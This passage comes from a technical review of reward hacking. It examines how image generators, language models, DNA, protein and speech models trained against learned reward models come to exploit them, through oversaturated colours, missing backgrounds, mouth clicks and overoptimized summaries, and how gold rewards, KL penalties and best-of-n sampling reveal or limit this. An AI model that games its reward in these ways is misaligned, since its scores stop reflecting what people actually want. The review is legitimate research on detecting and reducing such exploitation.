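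Scaling the LoRA weights is itself a way of staying close to the initial model. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) showed that, if the training loss is roughly bowl-shaped near its minimum, scaling has the same effect as a quadratic penalty on changes to the weights. A penalty of strength a gives

θ = (θ* + a · θ₀) / (1 + a)

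where θ* is the fully tuned model and θ₀ the initial one. Clark and colleagues scaled the weights by 0.75 for one set of sample images, which corresponds to a = 1/3. So Part B's remedy also helps a pathwise method with continuous outputs.

### Exploitation without the reward gradient

GRPO also works on image generators, but many recent ones use flow matching, whose deterministic sampler provides no choice of actions to reinforce. Flow-GRPO replaces this sampler with a random one that samples from the same distribution, then trains on scores as DDPO does. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to train the generator FLUX.1-dev on the reward model HPSv2. The score kept rising, but at around step 160 image quality began to collapse and the colours became severely oversaturated. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style while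 the score rose.

Other learned scores would not have revealed the problem. After training on HPSv2, FLUX.1-dev's score on a test of prompt following fell from 61.30 to 58.77, and its score on the style part of that test fell from 83.90 to 75.20. But three quality scores not used in training all rose: ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34, PickScore from 22.42 to 22.62, and the aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20.

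Wang and colleagues attribute the drift toward darker images to GRPO's rescaling of rewards. When a reward model gives similar images nearly the same score, the rescaling turns trivial differences into large advantages. To test this explanation, they kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of other images in the group that it beat. The drift became much weaker.

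The rescaling can't be the whole explanation, however, because GRPO rescales win rates in the same way, and an image that leads by a trivial margin still wins the comparison. Win rates limit the effect of outliers, which may explain part of the benefit. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven images with equal scores gets an advantage of 2.6 under ordinary GRPO, while the best of eight ranked images gets 1.5. Both runs used the same reward model without access to its gradient, yet one exploited it more than the other.

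Some of the most obvious exploitation involves rewards that have no usable gradient. GenEval, for example, checks whether a picture contains the objects specified in the prompt, in the right numbers and positions. When Liang and colleagues trained on it alone, their generators drew the right objects but often left out the background, sometimes from very early in training. Adding HPSv2.1 as a second reward made the scenes richer and delayed these shortcuts, but the shortcuts could still become dominant if training went on long enough.

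A policy that trains only on scores can also learn an approximation of the reward model's gradient. Liang and colleagues trained a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished image. The critic learned only from scores, but it is differentiable, and following its gradient during generation produced further gains.

### Discrete image tokens and overlooked artefacts

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which is closer to a language model than the other generators here because it produces an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, which a decoder turns into pixels. Sampling discrete tokens was not enough to prevent exploitation. Training on HPSv2 made the images' colours vivid and oversaturated, and the model's results on several measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on an object detector's score led to simpler scenes with the objects in the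 centre, and scores for human preference and aesthetic quality fell.

Model size affected the outcome. On a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, training the 1-billion-parameter model on HPSv2 raised its realism score from 0.355 to 0.452. The same training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's realism score from 0.547 to 0.475 but raised its aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653. The smaller model started much lower, so it may have had more room for real improvement.

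Every reward also led to distorted objects and duplicated limbs. To see why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such faults. HPSv2 rated the clean image higher in 53 per cent of the pairs, which is close to chance. The LAION aesthetic score was higher for the clean image in only 42 per cent, and ImageReward, the best of the existing reward models they tried, rated it higher in 68 per cent.

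Hong and colleagues interpret the faults as exploitation, but the reward model picks the clean image only 53 per cent of the time, so adding faults would do little to raise the reward. The faults may instead be side effects of changes that do earn reward, such as brighter colours. They could also come from random drift, which the reward model does not correct. If drift is the main cause, training on scores could make the faults worse, because its updates are noisier than those from the reward gradient.

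### A KL penalty changes the timing

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty reduces exploitation or only postpones it. They compared runs with and without the penalty at similar reward levels to control for the difference in speed. The penalized runs took longer to reach a given reward, but then showed qualitatively similar hacking. They concluded that the penalty "primarily changes the optimization timescale". They judged this by looking at images, so they could have missed a modest difference in quality.

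The finding is compatible with the earlier result that a strong enough penalty permanently limits exploitation, because comparing runs at equal reward excludes any penalized run that did not reach that reward.

The right strength for a KL penalty is hard to choose in advance. Jena and colleagues added KL penalties to DRaFT and trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore. SDXL produced good images with a penalty weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each weight required a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours.

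Jena and colleagues also argue that the usual penalty suits diffusion models poorly because it treats every denoising step alike. Early steps determine which of many possible compositions emerges, while later ones add detail. Their alternative uses mostly the original model for the early steps and gradually shifts to the tuned one. This recovered much of the original variety without retraining, and people who compared the images preferred them to DRaFT's.

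### Whether collapse is inevitable

Jena and colleagues argue that collapse doesn't depend on the training method. Expected reward is an average over the generator's outputs, so it reaches its maximum only when every output has the highest possible score. If one image scores highest for a given prompt, the generator that maximizes expected reward produces that image every time. The argument applies to DDPO, DRaFT and a language model that samples tokens. It also explains why dropout didn't help Clark and colleagues, since averaging over networks with randomly dropped units only creates another reward with its own maximum.

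A KL penalty changes this conclusion. Suppose two images start out equally likely and score 7.40 and 7.39. Without a penalty, the optimal generator produces only the first. With β = 0.1, it produces the first 52 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent.

The proof describes where training would end, but not how quickly it gets there. In the softmax model from the previous section, an output that scores one point higher than the only alternative takes 108 units of time to go from half of all outputs to 99 per cent. With a lead of 0.01 points, it takes about 10,800. DRaFT collapsed within a short training run, probably because the same parameters generate all its images and the gradient pushes them all towards similar features at once. Score-function training could take much longer to collapse and still have the same optimum.

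Jena and colleagues also say that reward hacking is not due to deficiencies in existing rewards, but this depends on counting any loss of variety as reward hacking. If a reward model scored every picture perfectly, the optimal generator would still repeat the highest-scoring picture. That picture would also be the best under the gold reward, so repeating it would not be exploitation in the sense used here. Oversaturated colours and missing backgrounds, by contrast, require a reward model that overrates them or fails to penalize them. The proof therefore shows that withholding the gradient can't prevent collapse at the optimum, but it doesn't show that every method must exploit a reward model's errors.

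### The same reward model under different gradients

HPSv2 appears in pathwise and score-function experiments, and on both continuous and discrete outputs.

| Study | Generator | Outputs | Gradient | Result of training on HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Continuous | Pathwise | More colourful, less photorealistic |
| Wang and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | Continuous | Score-function | Severe oversaturation from about step 160 |
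| Hong and colleagues | Janus-Pro | Discrete | Score-function | Vivid colours and oversaturation |

The similarity suggests that the exploit was determined by what HPSv2 scores highly, and that the reward gradient mainly affected how soon it appeared. Images vary in colour strength by chance, just as text samples vary in length, so strong colour is easy to find without the reward gradient. However, the generators differ in size and quality, and nobody measured their colours on a common scale.

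High-frequency noise is a better candidate for an exploit that depends on the reward gradient. It appeared in the ReFL run described earlier, whereas the score-function runs in this section mostly produced larger-scale faults, such as garish colours and missing scenery. But ReFL also scores an estimate of an unfinished image, which can look very different from the finished images a reward model was trained on. The noise could have come from scoring these estimates rather than from the gradient.

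None of these studies compares the two gradients at equal proxy reward. Clark and colleagues came closest when they plotted HPSv2 against PickScore to compare ways of limiting overfitting. Adding a DDPO or GRPO run to the same plot, with the same generator and prompts, would show whether the score-function method keeps more of its PickScore at each level of HPSv2. Human ratings would be a better measure than PickScore, because people are less likely to make the same mistakes as HPSv2.

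## Language models trained through relaxed tokens

Relaxed tokens let the reward gradient reach a text generator during training. In the GRADE experiments, a language model trained this way reached a higher reward than the same model trained with PPO or REINFORCE. But GRADE used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so the experiments can't show whether the text got better. Other researchers have checked gradient-guided outputs with a separate evaluator, but mostly when steering an already trained model or generating DNA, proteins or speech.

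### How GRADE passes the gradient through text

Nel fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, to continue film reviews from the IMDB dataset in a positive tone. Each prompt was the first sentence or two of a review, and the policy added up to 64 tokens. Training changed only a set of LoRA weights. The main variant, GRADE-STE, uses the straight-through estimator and works as follows:

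1. The policy computes its logits for the next token, and GRADE applies Gumbel-softmax to the 256 largest.
2. The straight-through estimator passes on the token with the largest weight, but sends the gradient back through all 256 weights.
3. The policy reads the chosen token and repeats the process. Because each token affects the later ones, the gradient also flows back through the rest of the continuation.
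4. The reward model scores the result, and the update raises the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model.

The reward model must share the policy's vocabulary because the same token weights have to apply to the reward model's embeddings. Nel therefore built it from Qwen3-4B as well, froze the transformer, and trained a small classifier on top with 5,000 labelled reviews. It classified more than 90 per cent of held-out reviews correctly.

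Training ran for 250 updates of 16 continuations each. Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 updates, so it had only fallen to about 1.82 when training stopped. The mixtures in the backward pass therefore never came close to single tokens.

| Method | Test reward | Spread of gradient (standard deviation) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
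| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| GRADE without straight-through | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | not given | 1.5 hours |

Without the straight-through estimator, GRADE feeds the mixtures themselves to both models. Its training reward stayed near 0.35, although the policy's text scored 0.590 in the test. The mixtures apparently scored worse than real text, whereas in the earlier two-token example a mixture scored far better than either token.

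### What GRADE's higher reward could mean

Nel tested the policies on 25,000 reviews not used in training. This shows whether a policy's learned behavior carries over to new prompts, but an exploit can carry over too. If the classifier overrates strings of praise words, a policy that adds them to every review will score well on any set of prompts.

GRADE-STE's test reward was also higher than its best validation reward, 0.686, probably because the policy had trained for longer by the time of the test. Validation took place every 100 updates, and the test came after update 250. Nel takes the higher test reward as a sign of good generalization.

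The comparison with the score-function methods is also questionable because REINFORCE barely changed its policy. All four methods used the same learning rate, and REINFORCE's KL divergence stayed near zero. Its score of 0.617 was therefore probably close to the untuned model's, which the results table omits. If so, PPO finished below its starting point, which would suggest a badly tuned run. REINFORCE might also have reached 0.763 with a higher learning rate or more updates, and its updates took half as long.

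GRADE-STE's KL divergence, by contrast, was about 10 to 12 nats, far more than the task required. If the untuned model wrote positive continuations half the time, raising that share to 76.3 per cent would require only 0.15 nats, by making the positive continuations it already wrote more likely. GRADE-STE's divergence was roughly 70 to 80 times as large. The excess could come from harmless changes in wording, or from text that the classifier overrates.

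These KL values are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. At 0.1 points per nat, the penalty would be between 1.0 and 1.2 points, more than the entire reward, so the policy would have done better on its objective by not changing. Yet Nel reports that the run's loss, which includes the penalty, decreased continuously. The plotted KL may therefore be on a different scale from the KL in the loss.

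GRADE reports no gold reward and no human ratings. A second sentiment classifier trained on other reviews, together with human ratings of fluency, would provide a gold measurement with little extra work. To distinguish faster exploitation from faster learning, Nel would also need to train the REINFORCE and PPO policies until they matched GRADE-STE's reward, then compare the gold scores. The reported result supports the claim that the gradient speeds up optimization, but it is not evidence for or against faster exploitation.

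### Why mixtures mislead a reward model

As in the two-token example, a reward model trained on real tokens has to extrapolate when its input is a mixture of embeddings. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, study this problem in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps. At each step, the model has a probability distribution over tokens for every blank. Their method, EntRGi, adjusts those distributions to raise the reward before the model fills in the next token, without changing the model's weights.

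Tejaswi and colleagues distinguish two errors. If the reward model reads the mixture, the error depends on how far the mixture lies from the nearest real token. If it reads a sampled token, as in the straight-through method, its score is reliable, but the gradient belongs to the sampled token while the update applies to the mixture. Both errors grow as the model becomes less certain. EntRGi gives the reward model a blend of the two:

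input = (1 − w) · mixture + w · sampled token, with w = H / ln K

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution for that position and K is the size of the vocabulary. When the model is nearly certain, w is close to 0 and the mixture is almost a real token anyway. When it is very uncertain, w approaches 1 and the reward model reads a real token. The maximum entropy is about 11 nats, so at an entropy of 5.5 the input lies halfway between the mixture and the sampled token. Such a point need not be near any real token either. The argument that EntRGi improves on the straight-through method rests on an assumption that the reward model's error stays small close to real tokens.

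The experiments give mixed evidence on how misleading plain mixtures are. With the language model Dream-7B, guidance through plain mixtures reached a lower reward than the straight-through method on all three sets of prompts at a sampling temperature of 0.1, but a higher reward on all three at 0.7. These rewards came from finished text, so they don't include credit for outputs that the model couldn't produce.

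### An outside judge for guided text

Tejaswi and colleagues also had LMUnit, a separate 72-billion-parameter judge, rate the finished text from 1 to 5 for qualities such as relevance, correctness and clarity. Their baseline without gradients was best-of-4. The table shows results for one set of prompts, RM-Bench, with reward models of three sizes. Each cell gives the reward of the best of four answers, followed by LMUnit's rating.

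| Reward model | Best-of-4 | Straight-through guidance | EntRGi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 4.09 / 4.01 | 4.21 / 3.95 | 4.49 / 3.98 |
| 1.7 billion | 5.11 / 4.02 | 5.11 / 4.00 | 5.70 / 4.04 |
| 4 billion | 13.03 / 4.06 | 13.11 / 4.05 | 13.67 / 4.09 |

In the middle row, Best-of-4 and straight-through guidance both reached a proxy reward of 5.11, which allows a rare comparison at equal reward. The judge's ratings differed by 0.02, within the margin of error. With the smallest reward model, both gradient methods raised the reward while the judge's rating fell slightly, as one would expect if they were exploiting the reward model. The differences are small, however, and on the other two sets of prompts EntRGi improved both the reward and the judge's rating with every reward model.

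Taking more gradient steps before each token should make exploitation worse. The largest drop in LMUnit's rating between four and five steps was 0.10 on the five-point scale, from 4.16 to 4.06. This doesn't support the claim in one of the paper's figure captions that the rating "collapses" beyond four steps. The reward also fell slightly in that case, so the drop doesn't look like exploitation.

Tejaswi and colleagues then developed RGRL, which generates answers with reward guidance and trains the model to make those answers more likely. After 500 updates, RGRL had beaten diffu-GRPO, a version of GRPO for diffusion language models, by up to 0.90 points of reward on one dataset. As in GRADE, the only score for this comparison came from the reward model used in training, here the 0.6-billion-parameter model that had shown slight signs of exploitation on RM-Bench. The two runs also differed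 in more than their access to the reward model's gradient, because diffu-GRPO had a KL penalty and the RGRL objective has none.

### Using the gradient only to suggest tokens

A method can use the reward gradient without giving the reward model a mixture of tokens as input. GGRO, from Lin and Zhang's *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), does this without changing the language model's weights. The model generates a segment of text normally until the entropy of its next-token distribution passes a threshold. GGRO then uses the reward gradient to estimate which replacement for the segment's first token would raise the reward most, inserts that token and has the model regenerate the segment. After up to eight rounds, it keeps the version with the highest reward.

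Lin and Zhang write that the token-level gradients of large reward models may be "noisy or semantically inconsistent". When they sampled replacement tokens in proportion to the gradient's estimates, the text often became incoherent, so GGRO always picks the top-ranked token. In their tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampling lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 95 to 89 per cent.

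The gradient still carries useful information. Lin and Zhang tested GGRO on harmful requests, with the model's reply already started in a compliant tone. A separate safety classifier judged 26 per cent of the replies unsafe, compared with 38 per cent when GGRO drew its candidates from the model without using the gradient. The benefit was much smaller on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. Accuracy was 54.0 per cent with the gradient and 52.9 per cent without it, a difference of about two answers out of 210.

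Each MMLU-Pro question has a correct answer, so accuracy also provides a gold measure for reward hacking. As Lin and Zhang gave best-of-n more samples, the reward kept rising but accuracy peaked and then fell. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, and its reward levelled off. The method that used the gradient therefore exploited the reward model less than the one that used only scores, contrary to the prediction in Part A.

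The likely reason is that GGRO searched less. It compared at most eight versions of a segment, while best-of-n chose among up to 48 complete answers. Lin and Zhang give the same explanation. They matched the two methods by computing time, not reward, so the result doesn't show which would be more accurate at the same reward.

SEA, another baseline in their experiments, uses the gradient more aggressively. It repeatedly adjusts the logits of a whole answer, samples new tokens, and has the original model repair the text. The scores below, for the smaller of the two language models tested (3 billion parameters), come from an independent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from the two question sets.

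| Method | Helpfulness, by Gemini | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 7.66 | 80.0% | 39.5% |
| SEA | 6.89 | 76.0% | 30.7% |
| GGRO | 8.11 | 86.0% | 44.6% |

SEA made the answers worse on every measure. This could be exploitation, but Lin and Zhang attribute it to incoherent text and do not report the reward that SEA reached. If the reward also fell, SEA failed to optimize it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, SEA improved accuracy on both question sets and lowered only the helpfulness score.

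### DNA and proteins with separate evaluators

DNA and proteins are sequences of discrete symbols, like text, but researchers can check them with models that predict physical properties. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) trained DNA and protein generators with a method called DRAKES. It uses Gumbel-softmax to make each denoising step differentiable, then backpropagates the reward through sampling, much as DRaFT does for images. The researchers trained each generator with and without a KL penalty.

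For DNA, the reward model predicted how strongly a 200-letter sequence would activate genes in a human liver cell line. A second network of the same design, trained on different chromosomes, scored the generated sequences. An independent classifier predicted whether the DNA would be accessible inside the cell, as active sequences of this kind should be.

For proteins, the generator received a target shape and generated an amino acid sequence meant to fold into it. The reward was predicted stability. Wang, Uehara and colleagues checked the shape with ESMFold, a network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence.

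| Generator | DNA: predicted activity | DNA: judged accessible | Protein: predicted stability | Protein: folds into target shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.544 | 90.9% |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 1.108 | 34.1% |
| DRAKES with KL penalty | 5.61 | 92.5% | 1.095 | 91.8% |

Removing the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold in both tasks. The DNA generator gained 0.83 in predicted activity, but the share of accessible sequences fell by ten percentage points. Its sequences also resembled the most active natural ones much less. The correlation between the two groups' frequencies of three-letter combinations fell from 0.887 to 0.307.

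The protein result is more informative because predicted stability, the proxy score, was almost the same with and without the penalty. Both generators were trained with the reward gradient, but the one with the penalty produced the right shape 92 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the other. For these proteins, staying close to the original generator prevented most of the damage, even though the gradient was available. This supports Part B, the part of the argument about ordinary text, and shows that blocking the gradient isn't necessary to avoid exploitation.

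The DNA experiment also shows that an evaluator can easily miss exploitation. The second activity network gave the unpenalized sequences higher scores, although it had been trained on different data. Wang, Uehara and colleagues explain that chromosomes contain many similar regions, so splitting the data by chromosome did not make the two networks independent. GRADE's test is weaker still because it uses the same reward model for training and evaluation.

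DRAKES has no PPO or REINFORCE baseline. The closest comparison is sequential Monte Carlo, which samples from the untuned generator and repeatedly copies the more promising partial sequences, judging them only by their scores. It reached a predicted activity of 4.15, with 39.9 per cent of sequences accessible. DRAKES with the penalty did better on both measures. For proteins, sequential Monte Carlo reached a stability of 0.659, with 93.8 per cent folding correctly. It never reached the scores at which the unpenalized generators failed, so the comparison doesn't show whether a method that uses only scores would also have failed at those levels.

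DNA has four letters and proteins use twenty amino acids, while a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. A mixture of four letters may be easier for a network to interpret than a mixture of thousands of words. All the evaluators were computer models, and Wang, Uehara and colleagues leave laboratory tests to future work.

### Speech tokens and human listeners

Many speech synthesizers contain a language model that turns text into discrete speech tokens, which later stages convert to sound. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) introduced DiffRO, which draws these tokens with Gumbel-softmax and feeds them to a speech recognizer. The reward is the log probability that the recognizer assigns to the original text. Since the recognizer takes tokens as input, not sound, the gradient doesn't have to pass through the later stages. *CosyVoice 3*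 (2025) adds a KL penalty and further rewards, such as emotion recognition and predicted audio quality.

In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used DiffRO to make speech more emotional. The model learned to exploit the emotion recognizer by producing mouth clicks and harsh consonants that raised the recognizer's score. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated speech from each system for emotion and naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5.

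| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Listeners agreed that DiffRO made the speech more emotional, so the reward was at least partly valid. Wang, Gao and colleagues call the DiffRO model's naturalness "substantially lower" than that of the model fine-tuned on recordings, but the two models' 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, and both overlap with the original model's. The clicks are a specific and believable exploit, but the ratings alone are weak evidence that DiffRO made speech less natural.

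RRPO keeps DiffRO's gradient and changes the reward model. It trains the emotion recognizer to be less confident, to handle mixtures of recordings, and to resist small adversarial changes to its internal representation of the speech. Listeners rated the resulting speech higher for both emotion and naturalness. However, RRPO also fine-tunes the recognizer on 10,000 labelled recordings of the target speaker, so better data may explain as much of the improvement as the added robustness does.

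Wang, Gao and colleagues argue that an exact gradient amplifies any flaw in the reward model and quickly leads the policy to exploit it. Their experiment shows that exploitation depends on the reward model, but it doesn't test the claim about the gradient because they didn't train a system on the same reward with PPO or GRPO. Clicks may also be common enough in ordinary samples for a score-based method to find them, in which case withholding the gradient would offer little protection.

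## PPO and best-of-n measured against a gold reward

In ordinary reward fine-tuning, a language model samples its tokens and learns from scores alone. If sampling protects against exploitation, the effect should appear here, and a gold reward makes it possible to check. Later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the gold reward first rises and then falls, both when they trained with PPO and when they only picked the best of n samples, without training.

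### A reward model in place of human judges

Collecting human ratings at every stage of many training runs would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They generated 100,000 comparisons by always labeling the answer it scored higher in each pair as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

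The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n. They used no KL penalty with PPO, except in one experiment that studied the penalty. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

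The gold model is a neural network of the same type as the proxies, so they may share errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their results might not transfer to human judges. They also acknowledge leaving out a second source of error, the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

### Two curves and their peaks

The results fit two simple formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and R is the gold reward:

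- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for the two methods. Roughly, α sets how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into that gain. (This β is not the KL price of earlier sections, which is written λ from here on.)

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For PPO, α − β log d − β = 0, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. After the peak, the best-of-n curve returns to the initial policy's level at four times the peak's KL divergence, and the PPO curve does so at about 7.4 times its peak's KL divergence.

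Suppose α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.4 and β = 0.15 for PPO. These are invented numbers, chosen to make the two peaks about equally high.

| KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n, gold reward | PPO, gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | **0.80** | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 28 | out of reach | **0.79** |
| 100 | out of reach | 0.55 |
| 207 | out of reach | 0.00 |

The best-of-n formula has passed a harder test than the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the gold reward well when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000. They say the PPO formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method.

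Larger proxies had a smaller β, and for PPO a single α fitted all proxy sizes. Small changes in β move the peak a long way. In the example above, lowering PPO's β from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from 28 nats to 106 and raises the gold reward there from 0.79 to 1.24. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

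### Exploitation by selection alone

Best-of-n changes no weights and uses no gradient of any kind. Its KL divergence from the initial model follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the initial model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

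KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Reaching 28 nats would take about four trillion samples, so those cells in the table above are empty.

The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, so selecting with a perfect reward model and selecting with a useless one give the same KL divergence. The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the formula is in general an upper bound. For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the algorithm draws.

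Best-of-n also can't make an answer more than n times as likely as it was under the initial model. At n = 60,000, log probability rises by at most 11 nats, which is little for an answer that starts hundreds of nats below zero. Its outputs are all samples from the initial model, so it meets the condition in Part B, that outputs stay near ordinary text, about as well as any optimizer could, but the gold reward still peaks and then falls as n grows.

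Gao and colleagues give an example with a 12-million-parameter proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, "A sponge" got the highest proxy score. With 100 samples and with 1,000, the top-scoring answer was the same sentence about a tornado's swirling cloud.

| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
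| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado answer is grammatical but wrong, and selecting by proxy reward found it in only a hundred samples. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole answer above the sponge answer, which shows that the gold reward is a stand-in too. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

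Part of the shortfall comes from picking winners by a noisy measure. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, then

expected gold gain = proxy gain · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

With equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward and the other half is noise. The gold gain is always a positive fraction of the proxy gain, so this effect alone can't make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training distribution.

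The initial model's own samples could lie outside that distribution even though the proxy was trained on text of the same kind. The 90,000 comparisons contain at most 180,000 answers, and on average only three of those would rank in the top 1 in 60,000 for their prompt. Best-of-60,000 returns an answer from about that level every time, so its answers belong to a group that is almost absent from the proxy's training data, even if they read as ordinary text.

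### PPO travels further to the same place

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL divergence and found that PPO both improved and over-optimized much more slowly than best-of-n. In the invented example, best-of-n has lost a third of its peak reward by 10 nats, while PPO is still improving. Someone who saw only that comparison might conclude that PPO resists exploitation.

The difference has more to do with how KL divergence grows under each method. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the previous update's policy, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much optimization different methods apply.

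When gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, the two methods look much more alike. PPO at first has a larger gap between the two rewards than best-of-n, but it then reaches a somewhat higher peak gold reward. By the test in the first section, PPO's slower exploitation per nat mostly reflects slower learning per nat.

PPO and best-of-n both use only the reward model's scores, so the experiment can't measure how much discrete sampling slowed exploitation. It does show that a policy exploits the reward model even without access to its gradient. Measuring the gradient's effect would require a third run with relaxed tokens and the same proxies.

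PPO and best-of-n search in very different ways but lose gold reward at similar proxy scores, which suggests that the proxy's errors affect the curve more than the choice of optimizer does. A pathwise method might therefore follow much the same curve. But it might also find high-scoring text that PPO and best-of-n would not reach, and these results don't rule that out.

### Over-optimized summaries

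Two years earlier, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had reported the same rise and fall with human judges. The researchers trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, they used PPO with a range of KL penalties to produce policies at different distances from the initial one. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by people.

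Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers preferred them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's predictions became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

PPO can move a policy far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. With this reward model, KL penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 per nat produced policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, respectively. The largest final model, whose summaries labellers preferred to the human-written ones, was at 14 nats. Stiennon and colleagues sampled from a policy at 250 nats to illustrate over-optimization.

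A divergence of 14 nats over 48 tokens is about 0.3 nats per token, so a typical token is 1.3 times as likely under the tuned policy as under the initial one. A divergence of 250 nats is 5.2 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 180 times as likely. The initial model would practically never write such a summary, and best-of-n would need about e²⁵¹ samples to move that far. PPO moved that far using only sampled tokens and reward scores, because each round of samples came from a policy that earlier rounds had already changed. Sampling therefore doesn't keep a policy near ordinary text if training goes on long enough.

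Stiennon and colleagues also over-optimized ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary and has no hidden weaknesses for a gradient to find. When they used ROUGE to choose the best of n summaries, quality peaked sooner and much lower than when they used the reward model. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labellers 62 per cent of the time on summaries from the models trained with human feedback.

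### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of PPO runs, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward followed the same curve against KL divergence whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made a run settle earlier on that curve, with much the same effect as stopping training at that point.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two, so they left it out of their other experiments. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They don't know why PPO's built-in limit on each update seems to lead to less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

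A penalty that acts like early stopping can still be useful. In the invented PPO example, a penalty that holds the policy at 28 nats secures the full gold reward of 0.79, while an unpenalized run that nobody stops loses all of it by 207 nats. A developer without a gold measurement can't see when to stop. They can set a penalty per nat in advance, but choosing a good one requires knowing roughly where the gold reward peaks.

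Evidence from other kinds of generator is mixed. Liang and colleagues' results with image generators fit the early-stopping account, but in the DRAKES protein experiments the penalty also reduced how much quality the generator lost in reaching a given score.

### How much optimization the data can support

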